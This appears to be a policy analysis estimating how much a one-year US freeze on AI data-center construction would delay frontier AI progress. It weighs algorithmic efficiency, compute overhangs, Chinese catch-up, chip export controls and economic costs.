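A developer can make a more capable model by training it with more compute or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Researchers call the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods "effective compute". If a developer uses 5 times as much compute as last year, with methods that are 3 times as efficient, its effective compute is 15 times as large.

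Better methods include new model designs and better training data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a small open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer weights. Its developers achieved this by carefully selecting and cleaning their data, and a construction pause would not prevent that kind of work.

But developers also need compute to find better methods, because they test new ideas by training models. If compute stopped growing, these experiments could slow down as well as the largest training runs.

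### A simple estimate

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a starting point. Citing data from Epoch AI, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of training compute at 4.5 times a year and the growth of efficiency at about 3 times. Suppose compute normally grows 5 times a year, and a law stops all of that growth for one year while methods improve as usual. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in effective compute counts as an equal step. The share of a normal year's progress that remains is:

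ln(efficiency growth) ÷ [ln(efficiency growth) + ln(compute growth)]

If methods improve threefold a year and computing power would otherwise grow fivefold, a year without growth in computing power would still allow 41 percent of normal progress. That share is the natural logarithm of 3 divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of 3 and 5, or 1.10 ÷ (1.10 + 1.61). Developers would end the year about 7 months behind where they would otherwise have been. If methods improved sixfold a year, 53 percent of normal progress would remain and the delay would be just under 6 months.

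Estimates of how fast AI algorithms become more efficient are very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, all between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and the estimates leave out much of post-training. The Epoch AI article's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

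| Yearly growth in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Progress during a one-year freeze | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 times** | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 30% | 8.4 months |
| **3 times** | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 41% | 7.1 months |
| **6 times** | Illustration | 53% | 5.7 months |
| **10 times** | Epoch AI's best guess | 59% | 4.9 months |
| **50 times** | High end of Epoch AI's range | 71% | 3.5 months |

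These figures support the critics who expect a year's freeze to delay frontier models by only months, but a 7-month delay would still matter. If the length of tasks models can handle keeps doubling every four months, the best models at the end of the freeze would handle tasks less than a third as long as they would have without it.

### Existing chips and unfinished buildings

The estimate assumes that compute stops growing on the first day. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, says the average AI data center takes about two years to build, so a law that stopped only new projects could leave compute growing for that long. The Moratorium Act would also stop work on half-built data centers, so compute would stop growing sooner. Even so, the first few months would probably look normal, because models already in training have their chips.

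Developers could offset part of the freeze by shifting existing chips to training. Epoch AI finds that frontier developers don't use most of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. They could outbid other customers for rented chips, or move their own chips from serving users to training. A developer that doubled its training compute this way would keep 66 percent of normal progress and lose about 4 months. It could do this only once or twice before running out of chips to shift, and it would have to pay more for chips or turn away customers.

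A freeze would also delay AI progress less if compute was already growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If training compute would otherwise have grown at that rate, a one-year freeze would delay progress by about 5½ months. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because developers can devote more of their chips to one run or let the run last longer, and they could still do both during a construction pause.

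### Whether methods would keep improving

The main published model of a compute slowdown suggests that the simple estimate overstates progress during a freeze. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that better methods come from experiments, that experiments need compute, and that new ideas may get harder to find. From these assumptions and the steady growth rates of compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025, they derive that halving compute growth would eventually halve time horizon growth. In their model, permanently stopping compute growth would eventually slow progress almost to a standstill.

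The researchers tested part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. Across 30 data points, time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, although the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers call the evidence limited.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time is delayed by seven years. These dates are now outdated, because time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling time they were based on. The forecast also covers a slowdown at one company, not a legal freeze.

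A simple example shows how their idea changes the estimate. Suppose the efficiency of AI methods initially grows at a rate of 3 times a year, but researchers with a fixed number of chips can add only the same amount of efficiency each year. Efficiency would rise from 1 to 2.1 after one year and 3.2 after two, instead of 3 and 9. A one-year freeze would delay progress by 8.7 months, and a two-year freeze would delay it by about 19 months instead of 14.

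| Assumption, if methods otherwise improve 3 times a year | Progress during a one-year freeze | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple estimate** | 41% | 7.1 months |
| **A developer doubles its training compute with existing chips** | 66% | 4.1 months |
| **Compute would have grown only 2.5 times anyway** | 55% | 5.5 months |
| **Methods improve more slowly without new chips** | 27% | 8.7 months |

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs past innovations and finds that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow such discoveries dramatically, because many of them needed little hardware. If current trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100 chips. Leading developers already have far more than that and would keep them under a construction pause, so their progress on methods might not slow much.

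The two findings are easier to reconcile if some methods work better at larger scales. Epoch AI describes tests comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Researchers might therefore discover a method on a small cluster during a freeze but get its full benefit only after compute started growing again. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes that models would still improve if the world's compute froze, but that the biggest gains seem to come from methods that depend on large amounts of compute.

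A freeze would buy less time if many AI systems doing research could make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests this with two models and gets opposite answers. In the first, research labor can easily replace compute. In the second, researchers need experiments close to the size of frontier models, so extra labor achieves little without extra chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits research, so they leave out the first possibility.

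Barnett warns that during a very long pause, better training methods could make limits on compute completely ineffective, for example if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

### Catching up after the pause

A delay is worth less if developers make up the lost time soon after the pause ends. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress once the agreement ended, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Researchers call this unused computing power an overhang.

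The paper models a laboratory that stops developing better models while its compute keeps growing. When it resumes, it has more chips and passes later milestones faster. This can reduce the total risk, because the laboratory spends more time with its current model but less with later, more dangerous ones. In the paper's example, an early pause lowers the risk even if nobody learns anything about safety, while a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it. The result assumes that the danger of each advance rises in proportion to its speed. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, even an early pause could raise the total risk.

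The objection is weaker against a construction pause. Developers would keep training models and using new methods during the pause, so they would have fewer untried ideas when it ended. Chip makers could stockpile chips, but their customers would still need data centers to put them in.

After a one-year freeze, compute would be one-fifth of what the previous trend would have reached. If it then grew 10 times a year instead of 5, it would take 2.3 years to return to the trend. If it grew at the old rate, the one-year delay would be permanent. Compute could jump more quickly if owners installed newer chips in existing data centers as soon as the ban ended.

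Congress could limit the jump by lifting the ban in stages, or by letting CAISI cap the growth of developers' compute, as the SAFE AI Act might. Even if developers later caught up, the delay would give safety researchers and legislators extra months before the next models arrived.

### Singapore's pause and building abroad

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity. It began accepting applications again in 2022, and in 2023 it chose four operators to share about 80 megawatts of new capacity under strict efficiency standards.

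The rest of the region kept building. Purser writes in Asterisk that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to data centers in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, has become a major data center hub.

Singapore's experience is good evidence that a small country can't hold back compute across its region. It doesn't show how much construction moved because of the pause, because Johor also had cheaper land, demand was rising everywhere, and companies announced several of their largest investments after the pause ended.

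Distance would not prevent a similar move out of the United States. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) studies what would happen if companies put new data centers where energy is plentiful and sent the computing there. The share of capacity still held up rose by only around 3 percent when the allowed delay in reaching users was cut from 100 to 50 milliseconds. Training a model is even easier to move, because no user is waiting for an answer. The paper identifies national restrictions on data and on foreign data centers as obstacles.

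But the United States would be much harder to replace than Singapore. In May 2025 it had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. Purser cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. OpenAI alone expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Other countries would need several years to find the power for everything American companies want to build, so construction moving abroad would undermine a one-year pause less than a five-year one.

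### Whether China would take the lead

*A Data Center Moratorium Is a Moratorium on America's Future* (Bustamante, 2026), an op-ed published by the energy company Exowatt, argues that a freeze would hand the country's AI future to competitors abroad. Nic Bustamante is a senior executive at Exowatt, which sells to data centers and would lose business in a freeze, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

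The worry that Chinese developers would catch up during a pause is reasonable, because the current gap is small. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best model with published weights at cybersecurity tasks. It scored about as well as the leading closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. If the gap is similar for other skills and Chinese developers kept their present pace, a freeze that delayed American developers by 7 months would erase their lead.

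Chinese developers might not keep that pace, because some of their progress comes from learning what American developers have done. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. The time it needs to catch up is L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u, where L is the leader's head start and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops.

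| Share of the follower's progress that it copies | Time to catch a stopped leader with a six-month head start |
|---|---|
| **None** | 6 months |
| **Half** | 8.3 months |
| **80 percent** | 12 months |

In Gan's main scenario, the copied share is 81 percent. He inferred this figure, rather than measuring it, from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a follower six months behind would need about a year to catch up.

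A construction pause would slow the leader without stopping it. In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed when both have equally capable models. American developers slowed to 41 percent of their normal speed would still be faster than that. Their lead would shrink, but China would not overtake them during a one-year freeze. China could overtake them in that time if its laboratories copy much less than Gan assumes.

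Comparing compute gives a similar result. In Epoch AI's 2025 count, the United States had five times as much compute as China. If American compute then stopped growing while China's increased 2.5-fold each year, the United States would still have twice as much after one year, and China would catch up after about 21 months. This assumes China could get enough chips.

A pause that China joined would avoid the race but create a problem of trust. Gan considers a joint halt to development in which both countries keep adding compute. A follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years of growing compute, which would leave the leader less time to respond. Under the costs Gan assumes, voluntary cooperation stops being workable after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half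 as much. The response time shrinks because compute grows, so freezing construction in both countries as well would stop the decline.

### American chips as leverage

The main reply to the fear that a pause would surrender ground to rivals is that the United States can limit their access to chips. Nvidia alone supplies more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that most frontier development happens in the United States, and that a short domestic pause could take advantage of this.

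Purser agrees that the leverage is real but says it is slowly eroding, because long-lasting export controls encourage China to develop its own chips. Smuggling weakens it too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips in computing power into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Trade records from 2024 and 2025 suggest that Malaysia is one route, since China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China.

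Licensed chip sales are another weakness. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, according to licensing records that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. That is more than the median estimate of all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. If each were about as fast as an H100, the approved chips would have increased China's compute by more than 40 percent. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China.

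Commerce also acted against indirect access to restricted chips. On 16 November it issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent them in overseas data centers. A week later it put trade restrictions on seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed had been a major Nvidia customer, and Commerce agents had spent months investigating it.

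American leverage therefore depends heavily on whether officials are willing to refuse chip sales and able to track chips through other countries. A president who paused construction at home but kept approving large sales to China would give up that leverage.

### What the export ban would do to allies and rivals

The Moratorium Act's export ban partly addresses the risk that construction would move abroad. If the ban worked, a company that couldn't build in Ohio couldn't put new American chips in Malaysia either. With construction also stopped at home, Nvidia would have almost nowhere to sell new chips for AI data centers, and the world's compute would grow much more slowly.

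It would also treat Britain and Japan the same as China until they passed comparable laws. Many allies buy American chips and have no large chip industry of their own, so they could lose more than China, which already faces restrictions and has domestic suppliers such as Huawei. Some might turn to Huawei, whose share of the world's AI compute is small but growing. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so American officials would have to rely on rules that cover some foreign goods made with American technology, and on Taiwan's help in enforcing them.

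Purser objects that the ban would use America's limited leverage to press its labor and environmental priorities on other countries. Congress could address much of that objection by requiring only that other countries limit frontier development. Allies would find that condition easier to accept, and it would be closer to the bill's stated aim of international cooperation on AI safety.

Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* recommends nearly the opposite policy, in which democracies would speed up permits and grid connections to attract data centers. Yet Carnegie says the world doesn't need faster construction overall, only a shift in relative progress toward democracies. A slowdown that China joined on equal terms would not by itself conflict with that goal.

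### What a freeze might cost

Carnegie estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5 percent of its value. At that rate, delaying 10 gigawatts of projects for a year would cost their owners about $50 billion.

The $50 billion total is only a rough guide. Carnegie modeled an individual data center, but a national freeze would make compute scarce everywhere. Owners of existing data centers could then charge more, so a company with both finished and unfinished sites might recover some of its losses. The total also excludes the income that construction workers and suppliers would lose.

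Other claims are harder to check. Amazon's warning about lost jobs and investment concerned only Oregon, and a state can lose projects to its neighbors in a way the whole country can't. Bustamante says a national freeze would not protect workers or communities. The effect on workers would depend partly on how long the freeze lasted, since a contractor might keep a crew together for a few months but probably not for two years.
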